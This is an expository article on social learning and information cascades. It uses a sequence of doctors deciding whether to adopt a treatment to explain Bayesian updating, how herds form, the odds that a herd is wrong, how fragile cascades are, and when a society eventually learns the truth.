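# Social Learning and Information Cascades: How People Who Learn from Each Other Can Stop Learning

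## Learning from the world and learning from other people

Social learning is any change in a person's beliefs that comes from what other people do, say or experience. For example, a diner might pick the fuller of two restaurants, or a surgeon might take up an operation because colleagues already perform it. Following others in this way is usually sensible because what they do provides evidence that the learner lacks, but it can go wrong even when nobody has made a mistake.

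Suppose a thousand people answer the same yes-or-no question in turn. Each has a little evidence, sees what everyone before her decided, and reasons faultlessly. Their combined evidence would settle the question, yet the group can end up knowing little more than two of its members knew between them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls a general version of this the Two-Signal Principle. Under suitable conditions, people's choices never reveal more evidence than about two of the strongest signals any one person could receive. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a small example in which a hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. At the outset, A has a 51 percent chance of being the better restaurant and B has 49 percent. Each person has also had one tip, and all the tips are equally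 reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but if the one person with a tip for A chooses first, all hundred eat at A.

The subject grew out of two lines of work. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people who start with the same probabilities must end with the same probability for an event if their final probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Models of herding followed in 1992, from Banerjee and, independently, from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade is a situation in which a person's best action is the same whatever her own evidence, so her action reveals nothing about that evidence.

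### A treatment that may or may not work

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment. The treatment is either better than the old one or not, and this unknown fact is the *state*. The *prior* is the probability a doctor gives to a state before seeing any evidence. Here it is one half, so nothing favours adopting or rejecting at the start. Each doctor then tries the treatment in her own practice and gets a good or bad result that the others do not see. This result, her *signal*, is external data, meaning that it comes from the world and not from other doctors.

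The *precision* of a signal, written p, is the probability that it points to the true state, and here p = 0.7. Each doctor has a 70 percent chance of a good result if the treatment works and a 30 percent chance if it does not. She wants her choice to match the state, so she adopts when she thinks it more likely than not that the treatment works.

The signals are also *conditionally independent*, which means that given the state, one doctor's result doesn't change the probability of another's. When the state is unknown, the results are still linked through it. If Ann gets a good result, the treatment probably works, so Bob's chance of a good result rises from 0.5 to 0.58. Conditional independence rules out any other link, such as a spoiled batch of the drug that both of them used.

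### Adding up evidence

Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given new evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A good result has probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it does not, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 7/3, while a bad result multiplies them by 3/7.

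Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the signal = log-odds before it ± ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.7 the step is ln(7/3), about 0.85, up for a good result and down for a bad one. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the size of this step the weight of evidence. Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where the cryptanalysts kept running scores in a unit Turing named the deciban. Good judged one deciban to be about the smallest weight of evidence that a person can notice. One doctor's result provides 3.7 decibans, which is noticeable but weak evidence.

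| Good results minus bad results | Log-odds | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.9998 |

Opposite signals cancel, and two agreeing signals give a probability of 0.845. Only the difference between the two counts matters: 502 good results and 500 bad ones support the same belief as two good results and no bad ones. The log-odds scale suits this counting because, as Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* points out, equal pieces of evidence move a belief by equal steps on that scale, whereas on the probability scale the steps shrink as the belief nears certainty. Adding the signals this way is correct only because they are conditionally independent. If Ann and Bob had both reported on the same patients, adding their results would count some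 of the evidence twice.

### What passes from one person to another

Bob can learn from Ann by seeing her signal, by hearing her exact belief, or by seeing only what she does.

If Ann shows Bob her records, he has all the evidence she had. Two good results raise his probability to 0.845, and one good and one bad leave it at 0.5. He can also judge the quality of her evidence, for instance by checking how many patients she treated and whether any were also his.

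Suppose instead that she tells him only her probability, 0.7. Bob knows that she began at one half and had a single result, so he can work backwards: the result must have been good. The general recipe is to multiply odds. For two people with probabilities a and b, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

When both doctors are at 0.7, this comes to 0.845, which is what Bob would believe if he had seen the records. Averaging, a rule philosophers have often proposed for such cases, would leave both doctors at 0.7 and give no weight to the agreement between two separate trials. Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy" when both parties end up more confident than either was alone, and they defend it with the example of a horse race. Two spectators who are each 80 percent sure that horse A won should both become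 surer once they compare notes.

*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2025) reaches the same formula by a different route. It considers a person who merges her opinion with each source's in turn, adjusting her other beliefs in a standard way after each merger, and asks which merging rules give the same final result whatever the order of the sources. Among rules that meet four fairly mild conditions, only multiplying odds gives the same result in every order. This rule merges 40 percent and 80 percent into about 73 percent, whereas averaging gives 60 percent. The argument covers people who are equally competent and equally well informed. For the formula to match a full Bayesian calculation in the doctors' case, the two bodies of evidence must also be separate and the prior odds must be even.

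People can still state the same probability on the basis of different evidence. Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who tosses it once and sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who tosses it four times and sees three heads and a tail. A listener whose own single toss came up tails should end at 1/2 after hearing from the first person and at 4/7 after hearing from the second, but both announce the same number. The doctors don't have this problem because their question has only two possible answers. Whatever mixture of results brought Ann to 0.7, her log-odds of 0.85 capture all the information in those results about whether the treatment works.

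Conditional independence matters here too. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) describes two agents (the people in the model) who each see a different toss of a fair coin. The state is whether the two tosses differ. Each agent gives the state a probability of one half, and exchanging probabilities never changes this, even though the two tosses together would reveal the state.

Most models of herding assume that people see only what others do, partly because actions are more credible than words. A trader can misstate an opinion for free, but a misleading bid costs money. How much an action reveals depends on how finely it can vary. If Ann gave the treatment to a share of her patients equal to her probability that it works, Bob could infer her belief from that share. A yes-or-no choice shows only whether her probability is above or below one half.

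When each doctor has only one result, the first doctor's choice still reveals hers, because she adopts the treatment after a good result and rejects it after a bad one. If the first doctor, Ann, has three results, her choice no longer reveals all of them. She adopts if at least two are good, which happens with probability 0.784 if the treatment works and 0.216 if it does not. When Bob sees her adopt, he raises his probability that the treatment works to 0.784. Ann's own probability is 0.7 if two of her results were good and 0.927 if all three were, but Bob cannot tell which.

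Seeing Ann's choice but not her results changes what Bob does. Suppose his own single result is bad. If he knew that Ann had two good results and one bad, he would put the probability that the treatment is better at exactly one half and have no reason to prefer it. Knowing only that she adopted it, he puts the probability at 0.61 and adopts it too. He would also adopt it after a good result, so a doctor who watches him learns nothing from his choice.

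### Public belief, pooled belief and common knowledge

The *public belief* is the probability that an outsider would assign to a state after seeing everyone's actions but none of their private signals. If Ann has a single result and adopts, the public belief that the treatment works is 0.7, whatever Bob has found in his own practice. The *pooled belief* is the probability that the agents would assign if they shared all their signals. Ten doctors with seven good results and three bad ones have a pooled belief of 0.967, even though no single result supports more than 0.7. When the pooled belief differs from the public belief, the agents' actions have not revealed all their private information.

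Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's example is an event where two people are present and see each other. If each had read about it alone, both would know of it, but neither would know that the other did.

Bob can infer Ann's result from her choice only if he knows how precise her signal is and that she adopts exactly when the evidence favours it. A doctor interpreting Bob's choice must also know that Bob knew these things about Ann, and each later doctor needs another layer of knowledge. The standard models assume all the layers at once by making the set-up and everyone's good reasoning common knowledge. Real doctors may well misjudge how much their colleagues knew.

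### What a group would know if it shared its signals

If every doctor enters her result in a public register, the public belief and the pooled belief are the same. Results are more often right than wrong, so the tally moves towards the truth by an average of 0.4 of a step per doctor (0.7 minus 0.3), while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of doctors. Among 11 doctors, the majority of results is wrong about 8 percent of the time. Among 101 doctors, this happens about 13 times in a million. Among a thousand, the chance that correct results are not in the majority is below one in 10^37.

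Mossel and Tamuz prove that the probability of error falls exponentially with the size of the group. They also show that agents can reach the pooled belief without a shared register if their signals are conditionally independent and they keep exchanging exact beliefs on a connected network. The same arithmetic underlies several results about majority voting that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe as the technical core of the case for democracy as a way of finding the truth.

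The benchmark is reliable only if its assumption about the signals is true. Suppose the thousand doctors had all read the same report instead of running trials. The report is right with probability 0.7, and each doctor had a small chance of misreading it. Pooling their readings would show almost beyond doubt what the report concluded. But if the report's conclusion was favourable, the probability that the treatment works would still be 0.7, even with a thousand more readers.

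When the signals are separate, the register is more informative than a list of past decisions. A doctor who gets a bad result but adopts because of the earlier entries still adds that result to the register, and a long enough run of bad results will lead later doctors to stop adopting. If later doctors could see only her decision, they couldn't distinguish her from a doctor whose result was good. Bikhchandani and colleagues made this comparison in their 1992 paper.

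## How an information cascade forms

Without the public register, each doctor sees her predecessors' choices but not their results. Ann decides first, followed by Bob, Carol, Dan and the rest of the profession. Each has one result of precision 0.7. The model assumes that a doctor follows her own result when she finds the two choices equally good.

### The first four doctors

Ann has only her own result to go on, so her choice reveals it.

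Suppose Ann adopts. If Bob's result is also good, his probability that the treatment works is 0.845, and he adopts too. If his result is bad, it cancels Ann's, the probability falls to 0.5, and he rejects under the tie rule. So Bob's choice, like Ann's, reveals his result.

If Bob adopts, Carol knows that there were two good results before hers. A good result of her own would raise her probability to 0.927, and a bad one would cancel one of the earlier two and lower it to 0.7. Both are above one half, so she adopts either way.

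Dan sees three adoptions but should count only the first two. Carol would have adopted whatever her result, so her adoption had probability 1 whether or not the treatment works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so Dan starts from the same log-odds as Carol, 1.69. Like her, he adopts whatever his own result. So does everyone after him, and the public belief stays at 0.845 however long the line becomes.

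| Doctor | Choices seen | Public belief | After a good result | After a bad result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | none | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | follows her result |
| Bob | 1 adoption | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.5 | follows his result |
| Carol | 2 adoptions | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.7 | adopts regardless |
| Dan | 3 adoptions | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.7 | adopts regardless |
| The thousandth doctor | 999 adoptions | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.7 | adopts regardless |

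If Ann and Bob both reject, everyone from Carol on rejects too. If they choose differently, their results cancel. Carol's probability is then back at one half, so she follows her own result, as Ann did, and Dan is in Bob's position. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), which applies the model to comparisons between pairs of items, treats the process as a random walk. For the doctors, the score starts at zero, rises by one when a choice reveals a good result, and falls by one when a choice reveals a bad result. It stops changing once it reaches +2 or −2.

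### The definition

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues define an agent as being in a cascade if her best action is independent of her private signal. Her best action must be the same for every signal she might have received, so Carol is in a cascade after two adoptions even if her own result is good and would have been enough to make her adopt. In terms of log-odds, a doctor is in a cascade when the public log-odds are further from zero than her own signal could move them. For Carol, the public log-odds are 1.69, and her signal can move them by only 0.85.

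In a *herd*, everyone from some point on takes the same action. A herd is defined by what people did, whereas a cascade depends on what a person would have done with a different signal. In the doctors' case a cascade always produces a herd, because each new doctor is in the same position as the last. In other models a cascade can end after one person, for instance if the next person has much better evidence.

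### How often everyone is wrong

Suppose the treatment works. Ann and Bob both get good results with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a correct cascade starts with Carol. They both get bad results with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a wrong cascade starts. With probability 0.42 their results differ, and the next pair of doctors starts over. The chance that five pairs in a row get different results is about 1.3 percent, and for ten pairs it is less than 2 in 10,000, so a cascade is practically certain to start early.

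The chance that it is the correct one is the share of 0.49 in the total for the two kinds of cascade:

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845

This equals the public belief in an adoption cascade, so the doctors judge the strength of their evidence correctly. They know there is a 15.5 percent chance that the whole profession is making a mistake, but nothing they can see would help them find out whether it is.

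Each pair of doctors has a 0.58 chance of starting a cascade, so a cascade starts after an average of 1/0.58 pairs, or about 3.4 doctors. In a line of a hundred, the results of the other ninety-six or so affect nobody's choice. With a public register, the majority among 101 doctors would be wrong about 13 times in a million, compared with about 155,000 times in a million for doctors in a cascade.

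Doctors in a cascade still do better than they would alone. A doctor who ignored her colleagues would be right with probability 0.7. The cascade raises this to 0.845, a little under half of the possible improvement. The gain is much smaller when signals are noisier. At a precision of 0.51, the cascade is correct only 52 percent of the time, although pooling ten thousand such results would give the correct answer about 98 percent of the time.

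The rule for ties affects these figures. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues had indifferent people toss a coin. Under that rule, Bob sometimes adopts despite a bad result, so two adoptions are weaker evidence than two good results. At p = 0.7, their formula gives a 0.753 probability of a correct cascade, and a cascade, correct or not, starts after about 2.5 doctors on average. Learning otherwise stops in the same way.

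### What Carol's choice costs the others

When Carol adopts, she does the best she can for her own patients, but she also withholds evidence that every later doctor could have used. Economists call such side effects externalities. This one is an *information externality* because Carol's choice affects what others can learn, an effect she has no reason to consider.

Changing Carol's choice shows how large the effect is. Suppose that after two adoptions she follows her own result anyway, that everyone knows she does so, and that all later doctors act in their own interest as before. If her result is good, the public belief rises to 0.927 and a cascade begins on stronger evidence. If it is bad, the public belief drops to 0.7 and Dan's choice becomes informative again. Doctors far down the line are then right with probability 0.897 instead of 0.845. In a line of a thousand, this comes to about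 fifty more correct choices, while Carol's own chance of being right falls from 0.845 to 0.7. No doctor who cared only about her own decision would accept that lower chance. Banerjee independently described the same effect and called it the "herd externality".

### The order of the results

Suppose the first four results are good, good, bad and bad, in that order. Ann and Bob adopt, and so does everyone else. If the order is instead bad, bad, good and good, everyone rejects. The pooled belief is one half in both cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such outcomes path dependent, because they depend on the order of the evidence as well as its content.

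The imbalance can be far greater, as in Banerjee's restaurant example, where one early tip prevailed over ninety-nine later ones. Two separate medical communities with equally good doctors could settle on opposite practices because of the first few patients in each. An observer who saw only the uniform behaviour within each community might look for a deep local cause that doesn't exist.

### One new result against thousands of adopters

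Suppose five thousand doctors have adopted the treatment in a cascade, and a journal then publishes one bad result that is as precise as any doctor's own. The public belief falls from 0.845 to 0.7. The next doctor still adopts if her own result is good, but a bad one now brings her to 0.5 and she rejects. Her choice depends on her result, so the cascade has broken. One result was enough to break it because all but the first few of the five thousand adoptions provided no evidence about the treatment.

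Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade *fragile* if publishing one signal, drawn from the same distribution as a single person's private signal, could make the next person's action depend on her own signal. Breaking a cascade does not always reverse it. After the journal's bad result, the doctors' choices reveal information again until a new cascade forms, which may well favour the treatment again. If the original adoption cascade was wrong, the published result has a 70 percent chance of being bad, and the profession has a 41 percent chance overall of ending up rejecting the treatment. If the cascade was right, one published result overturns it only 1.4 percent of the time.

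When people break ties by flipping a coin, a published result slightly less precise than a private one can be enough to break a cascade, because the cascade may rest on one good result and a coin toss. Publishing results repeatedly makes a correct cascade much more likely. In a numerical example from the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, with p = 0.75, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if nothing is published. Publishing an average of one result per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and publishing ten raises it to 0.98.

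The same paper contrasts cascades with other causes of conformity. When people conform because a group punishes deviants, or because they benefit from using what everyone else uses, the behaviour becomes harder to dislodge as more people adopt it, but a cascade does not become harder to dislodge as it grows.

A cascade can break if people merely suspect that the facts have changed. In another example from the paper, there is a 10 percent chance that the state is drawn again after the hundredth person. The right action then changes with probability 0.05, but behaviour reverses with a probability of more than 0.0935. This result depends on fairly precise signals (p = 0.9) and on people flipping a coin when the evidence is tied. The doctors have less precise signals (p = 0.7) and follow their own results in a tie, so the chance of a new draw would have to be at least 42 percent before any doctor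 in a cascade consulted her own result again.

### A slightly better-informed first doctor

Suppose Ann's result has precision 0.71 and everyone else's has 0.7. If she adopts, Bob's belief that adopting is right stays slightly above one half even after a bad result of his own, so he adopts regardless of his result, and so does everyone after him. The entire profession now relies on Ann's single result and is right with probability 0.71, compared with 0.845 if all doctors were equally informed. Ann's extra precision raises Bob's chance of being right by 0.01 but lowers late doctors' chance by 0.135. As Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992, everyone after Bob would prefer Ann to be slightly worse informed than the rest. Late doctors would gain from her expertise only if her precision exceeded 0.845.

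A public announcement has the same effect. If a health agency issues a finding of precision 0.71 before Ann decides, even Ann ignores her own result, and so does everyone after her. Better information makes each person more willing to ignore her own signal, and the harm this does to later people can outweigh the benefit of the information.

If Ann came second, her choice and Bob's would reveal both their results, so later doctors would have at least two results to draw on. But when people can choose when to act, the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. In a 1997 model by Zhang, described in a survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people know how precise their own signals are but not how precise other people's are. Everyone waits until the person with the most precise signal acts, and then all the others immediately copy her.

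### A wrong herd with a continuous choice

The doctors have only two options, but Banerjee showed that a wrong herd can form and information can be lost even when people choose from a continuum. His model has an asset for every number between 0 and 1. One asset pays off and the others pay nothing. Each person receives a tip about the right number with probability α. The tip is correct with probability β, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1.

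The first person follows her tip if she has one. If she has none, she chooses 0, which by convention shows that she had no tip. The second person copies the first if he has no tip of his own. If he has a different tip, the two tips are equally likely to be right, and Banerjee assumes that he follows his own.

Now suppose the first two people have both chosen 0.38, and the third has a tip for 0.61. The second person may have had no tip and simply copied the first. But if he also had a tip for 0.38, that number must be right, because two random numbers from a continuum almost never coincide. This possibility makes 0.38 more likely than 0.61, with odds of 1 + αβ/(1 − α) to 1. The odds are 1.7 to 1 if half of all people get tips and a tip is right with probability 0.7. The third person therefore ignores her tip and chooses 0.38. Later people do the same unless their own tip matches a number that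 someone has already chosen.

The herd is wrong if the first person with a tip was misled and someone without a tip starts copying before anybody has found the right number. The chance that nobody ever finds it, however many people there are, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

With the same figures, this is about 18 percent. If the same people had chosen without seeing one another's choices, about 35 percent of a large group would have picked the right asset. When tips are right only one time in ten, the chance that nobody finds it rises to 82 percent.

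Continuous choice doesn't help here because being close to the right number is worth no more than being far away. The third person therefore has no reason to move from 0.38 a little way towards 0.61. If she did, others could infer her tip from the distance. Banerjee compares this with a case in which people guess the mean of a normal distribution and lose more the further off they are. Each person's best guess then combines her own signal with the earlier guesses, so later people can work out her signal, and the guesses converge on the truth.

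### What the argument assumes

The argument that learning stops has four main premises:

1. People see earlier choices but not the signals behind them.
2. Choices are coarse, so that many different beliefs lead to the same action.
3. Each person chooses what is best for herself and gives no weight to what others could learn from her choice.
4. Everyone reasons correctly, and this is common knowledge, as is the set-up.

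Early choices move the public belief until it outweighs any one person's signal. From then on, a self-interested person choosing among only a few options takes the same action whatever her signal is. Later people know this, so they learn nothing from her action, and the public belief stops changing. The argument also assumes that signals are free and that no single signal is overwhelmingly strong.

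**Signals that others can see.** A public register of every result would keep doctors learning, but partial sharing may not be enough. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues points out that seeing a predecessor's signal is much like having a more precise signal of one's own, which makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Sharing in real conversation tends to be partial, since people often leave out reasons they picked up from someone else.

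If doctors' choices revealed their exact beliefs, as in the earlier case of treating a share of patients, no cascade could form. Banerjee's model shows that a continuum of options is not enough to prevent one. Small differences in belief must also make it worthwhile to choose differently.

**People who care what others learn.** Doctors who wanted to inform their successors could follow their own results for a while, as Carol did in the calculation above. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much of this is ideal. In its model, the person in position t acts only on her own signal with some probability, and otherwise acts as an ordinary Bayesian. Nobody knows which predecessors did which, but everyone knows the probabilities. Dissent is then informative even during a cascade. At p = 0.7, people who act on their own signals dissent 7/3 times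 as often in a wrong cascade as in a correct one, so the number of dissenters gradually shows whether the cascade is correct.

People who follow their own signals are still wrong 30 percent of the time, so they must become rarer as the line grows, but never stop appearing. Peres and colleagues proved that the best probability of the person in position t following their own signal is a constant divided by t, and that the chance of error then falls in proportion to 1/t. For the doctors, the formula gives a constant of about 24. Roughly the first 24 doctors would always follow their own results. The thousandth would do so 2.4 percent of the time, and her chance of error would be about 0.7 percent.

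Rewarding originality changes people's incentives without relying on altruism. Banerjee considered a larger prize for the first person to choose the right option. People then follow their own tips for longer, but they still join the crowd once more than a certain number have chosen the same option. If the extra prize is small, the herd forms as early as before.

Mistakes in reasoning can help or harm later doctors, depending on the mistake. If the first ten doctors all greatly overestimate the precision of their own results, each follows her own, and later doctors who know this have ten results to learn from. Mistakes do harm if doctors forget that their colleagues were also watching one another. Dan would then count Carol's adoption as a third good result. After ten adoptions, the next doctor would put the probability that the treatment works at 0.9998, when the evidence supports only 0.845.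 One bad result in a journal would no longer sway her, and the cascade would become harder to overturn with every doctor who joined it. The fragility of a cascade therefore depends on people knowing how little evidence supports it.

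## When learning stops and when it only slows

Until now, every doctor's result has carried the same weight, so a lead of two earlier choices could always outweigh it. Real evidence varies in strength. One doctor sees a slight improvement in a few patients, while another sees someone recover from a disease that almost always kills. With evidence like this, doctors can all end up making the same choice without anyone being in a cascade. Learning may also continue indefinitely, though often very slowly.

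### Herds without cascades

Suppose each doctor's trial gives a score s between 0 and 1, with higher scores favouring the treatment. Bikhchandani and colleagues give two examples of how the scores might depend on the state. Each example is a pair of densities, which show how often scores near each value occur.

In one example, a doctor's score s, between 0 and 1, has density 1/2 + s if the treatment works and 3/2 − s if it doesn't. A perfect score of 1 is only three times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't, and a score of 0 is equally strong evidence the other way. If the doctor initially gives the treatment a one-half chance of working, her own score can't move that probability below 0.25 or above 0.75. Signals like these are *bounded*, meaning there is a limit to how strong any one of them can be.

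In the other example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so the likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s). This ratio is 9 for a score of 0.9 and 99 for a score of 0.99, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1. These signals are called *unbounded* because arbitrarily strong ones are possible in both directions, even if rare.

A doctor adopts the treatment if her score is above a cutoff, which falls as the public belief rises. Others see her adopt, so they learn only that her score was above the cutoff. Let r be the odds, before she chooses, that the treatment works. With unbounded scores, the cutoff is 1/(1 + r). Her score exceeds it with probability r(r + 2)/(1 + r)² if the treatment works and r²/(1 + r)² if it doesn't. The ratio of the first probability to the second is (r + 2)/r, so an adoption raises the odds from r to r + 2. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Pathological Outcomes of Observational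 Learning* derive a general version of this rule. With bounded scores, the same steps give new odds of r(7 + 3r)/(1 + 5r).

The table shows the public belief when every doctor so far has adopted.

| Adoptions so far | Results of precision 0.7 | Bounded scores | Unbounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.682 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.875 |
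| 10 | 0.845 | 0.749 | 0.955 |
| 100 | 0.845 | just under 0.75 | 0.995 |

With results of precision 0.7, Carol and everyone after her are in a cascade, and the herd follows from that.

With bounded scores, no doctor is ever in a cascade. The odds approach 3 to 1 but never reach that level, so a low enough score would always make the next doctor reject. But the score needed soon becomes extremely unlikely. After a hundred adoptions, the chance that the next doctor rejects is less than one in 10^20, even if the treatment is useless. This is a *limit cascade*, in which public belief approaches a level short of certainty and doctors eventually all take the same action, which may be the wrong one. If the treatment doesn't work, there is about a 15 percent chance that every doctor from Ann onwards adopts it.

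With unbounded scores, a herd can form without a cascade or a limit cascade. If the treatment works, the probability that no doctor ever rejects it is 2/π, or about 64 percent. In that case, the public belief rises towards 1, but each doctor would still have rejected the treatment after a low enough score.

A single rejection after a long run of adoptions lowers the public belief sharply, to about one half with bounded scores and about one third with unbounded ones. Others can infer that only a very bad score would have made a doctor break with so many colleagues. After any choice, the public belief either favors the option chosen or is exactly one half, because the person who chose knew everything the public knew plus her own signal. Economists call this the overturning principle.

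### Why public belief settles, and where

After Ann adopts in the original example, the public belief is 0.7. Bob then adopts with probability 0.58, which raises it to 0.845, or rejects with probability 0.42, which lowers it to 0.5. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.7. Public belief is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. This is because, if people could expect it to rise, they would already have reason to raise it.

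Public belief is a probability, so it is also bounded between 0 and 1, and a bounded martingale must converge. To see why, imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if the treatment works and always trades at a price equal to the public belief. Suppose the price kept swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader could buy at each low and sell at each high, gaining at least 20 cents per swing and never risking more than 40 cents on an unfinished trade. But every trade is at a fair price, so no strategy can have a positive expected profit. Endless swings must therefore have probability zero. The same argument works for any pair of prices, so the price must settle.

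This shows only that the movements die out. They may die out because the answer has become clear or because people's choices no longer provide evidence. In the original cascade, the public belief stops at 0.845 or 0.155. With bounded scores, it can settle only at 0.75 or 0.25, because those are the only values that another choice can leave unchanged. Rejections must also stop as the belief approaches 0.75, since each one would lower it to 0.5 or below.

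Public belief can't converge to certainty in something false. It is an accurate probability, so the treatment works in 99 percent of the histories that lead to a public belief of 0.99. By the same reasoning, a herd with bounded scores is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a doctor who used only her own score.

### When society learns the truth

Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that when there are two states, finitely many actions and shared preferences, society learns the truth if and only if signals are unbounded.

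If signals are bounded and the strongest possible score has a likelihood ratio of 3, a doctor's choice can depend on her score only while the public odds are between 1/3 and 3. Her choice can at most triple those odds, because it can't be stronger evidence than the best possible score. The odds therefore never exceed 9 to 1, however many people choose. This is the reasoning behind the Two-Signal Principle. Public belief stays at or below 0.9, so at least one herd in ten must be wrong. With the bounded scores above, herds are wrong more often than that, because an adoption shows only that a score was above the cutoff.

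Suppose that signals are unbounded and the public belief that the treatment works settles short of certainty, say at 0.9. A doctor would still reject the treatment whenever her own signal was bad enough, and this would happen more often if the treatment didn't work. Each doctor's choice would therefore in effect give an outsider another signal of roughly constant strength. Over time these signals would reveal whether the treatment works, so the belief couldn't stay at 0.9. The belief must therefore approach 0 or 1, and since it can't approach certainty in a falsehood, it approaches the truth. Doctors also eventually settle on the correct action. If the belief approaches 1, for example, rejections must eventually stop, because by the overturning principle each one would bring the belief down to one half or less.

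Evidence can also be unbounded in only one direction. Suppose the treatment occasionally produces a near-miraculous recovery, but no bad result is ever conclusive. If the profession has wrongly rejected the treatment, a doctor will eventually see such a recovery and adopt it, but if the profession has wrongly adopted it, it may never change. Learning can then succeed when the treatment works and fail when it doesn't.

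The theorem also assumes that everyone wants the same thing in each state. The Ohio State notes illustrate Smith and Sørensen's alternative with drivers in Texas, 70 percent of whom are heading for Houston and 30 percent for Dallas. The high road is right for Houston drivers in one state and for Dallas drivers in the other, but nobody knows who is going where. At some levels of public belief, the same share of all drivers takes the high road in both states. Traffic then provides no evidence about the state, so learning stops. There is no cascade or herd, because drivers still use their own signals and keep splitting between the roads. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning* and showed that beliefs starting near such a point can converge to it.

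### How finely people can choose

No cascade can form if each doctor treats a share of her patients equal to her belief. Squared-error losses give her a reason to do so. The right share is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't, and her loss from choosing a share a is the square of its distance from the right share. If she gives the treatment a probability b of working, her expected loss is

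b(1 − a)² + (1 − b)a²

which is smallest when a = b. Even results of precision 0.7, which are bounded, then eventually reveal the truth.

Suppose a hospital rule reserves a quarter of patients for the old treatment, so the share given the new one can't exceed 3/4. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this cap to show how cascades return. Every belief above 0.75 now leads to the same choice. In the doctors' case, once good results outnumber bad ones by three, the public belief is 0.927, and even a bad result leaves the next doctor at 0.845. She gives three quarters of her patients the new treatment whatever her result is, as does everyone after her. If the treatment doesn't work, the chance of ever reaching that lead is (3/7)³, or 7.9 percent, about half the chance of a wrong cascade when doctors can only adopt or reject. No similar cascade can start at the low end, because the share can fall all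 the way to zero.

A gap in the middle of the range of options can also end learning. In an example from *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026), people can choose 0 or anything from 1/2 to 1. A doctor who may either avoid the treatment or give it to at least half her patients will avoid it whenever her belief is below 1/4. A run of bad results can then end learning even though she has infinitely many options.

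Ali (2018), as described by Bikhchandani and colleagues, calls a choice *responsive* if, roughly, even small differences in belief change the best action. If choices are responsive, people eventually learn, whatever the distribution of signals. A choice among a finite set of options can't be responsive, because at least one option must be best for a whole range of beliefs. Lee showed in 1993 that with squared-error losses and two-valued signals, a finite set of options leads to cascades that may be wrong. Adding options usually makes choices more informative, but a new option can hasten a cascade if it is an attractive compromise that people settle on too early.

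### How slow learning can be

No data set could establish whether signals are truly unbounded. If a thousand trials produce no overwhelming result, such results might never occur, or they might occur once in a billion trials. Bikhchandani and colleagues accept this point and regard the choice between assuming bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience.

The choice matters less over a realistic period because very rare signals take a long time to have an effect. Suppose doctors get ordinary results of precision 0.7, except that one trial in a million settles the matter. Society will eventually learn the truth, but if a herd is wrong, the chance that any of its first thousand doctors finds out is only about 0.1 percent. A million further adoptions without a rejection would raise the public belief only from 0.845 to 0.937. So for a real profession, it is more useful to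 ask how often strong evidence turns up than whether it is possible in principle.

When everyone's signals are public, log-odds grow in proportion to the number of people. In *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) proved that log-odds always grow more slowly than this when people see only one another's choices between two actions. An adoption is evidence only to the extent that the doctor might have rejected the treatment. Late in a correct herd, each adoption adds to the log-odds roughly the probability that a doctor would have rejected the treatment if it didn't work, and this probability approaches zero as the public belief approaches certainty.

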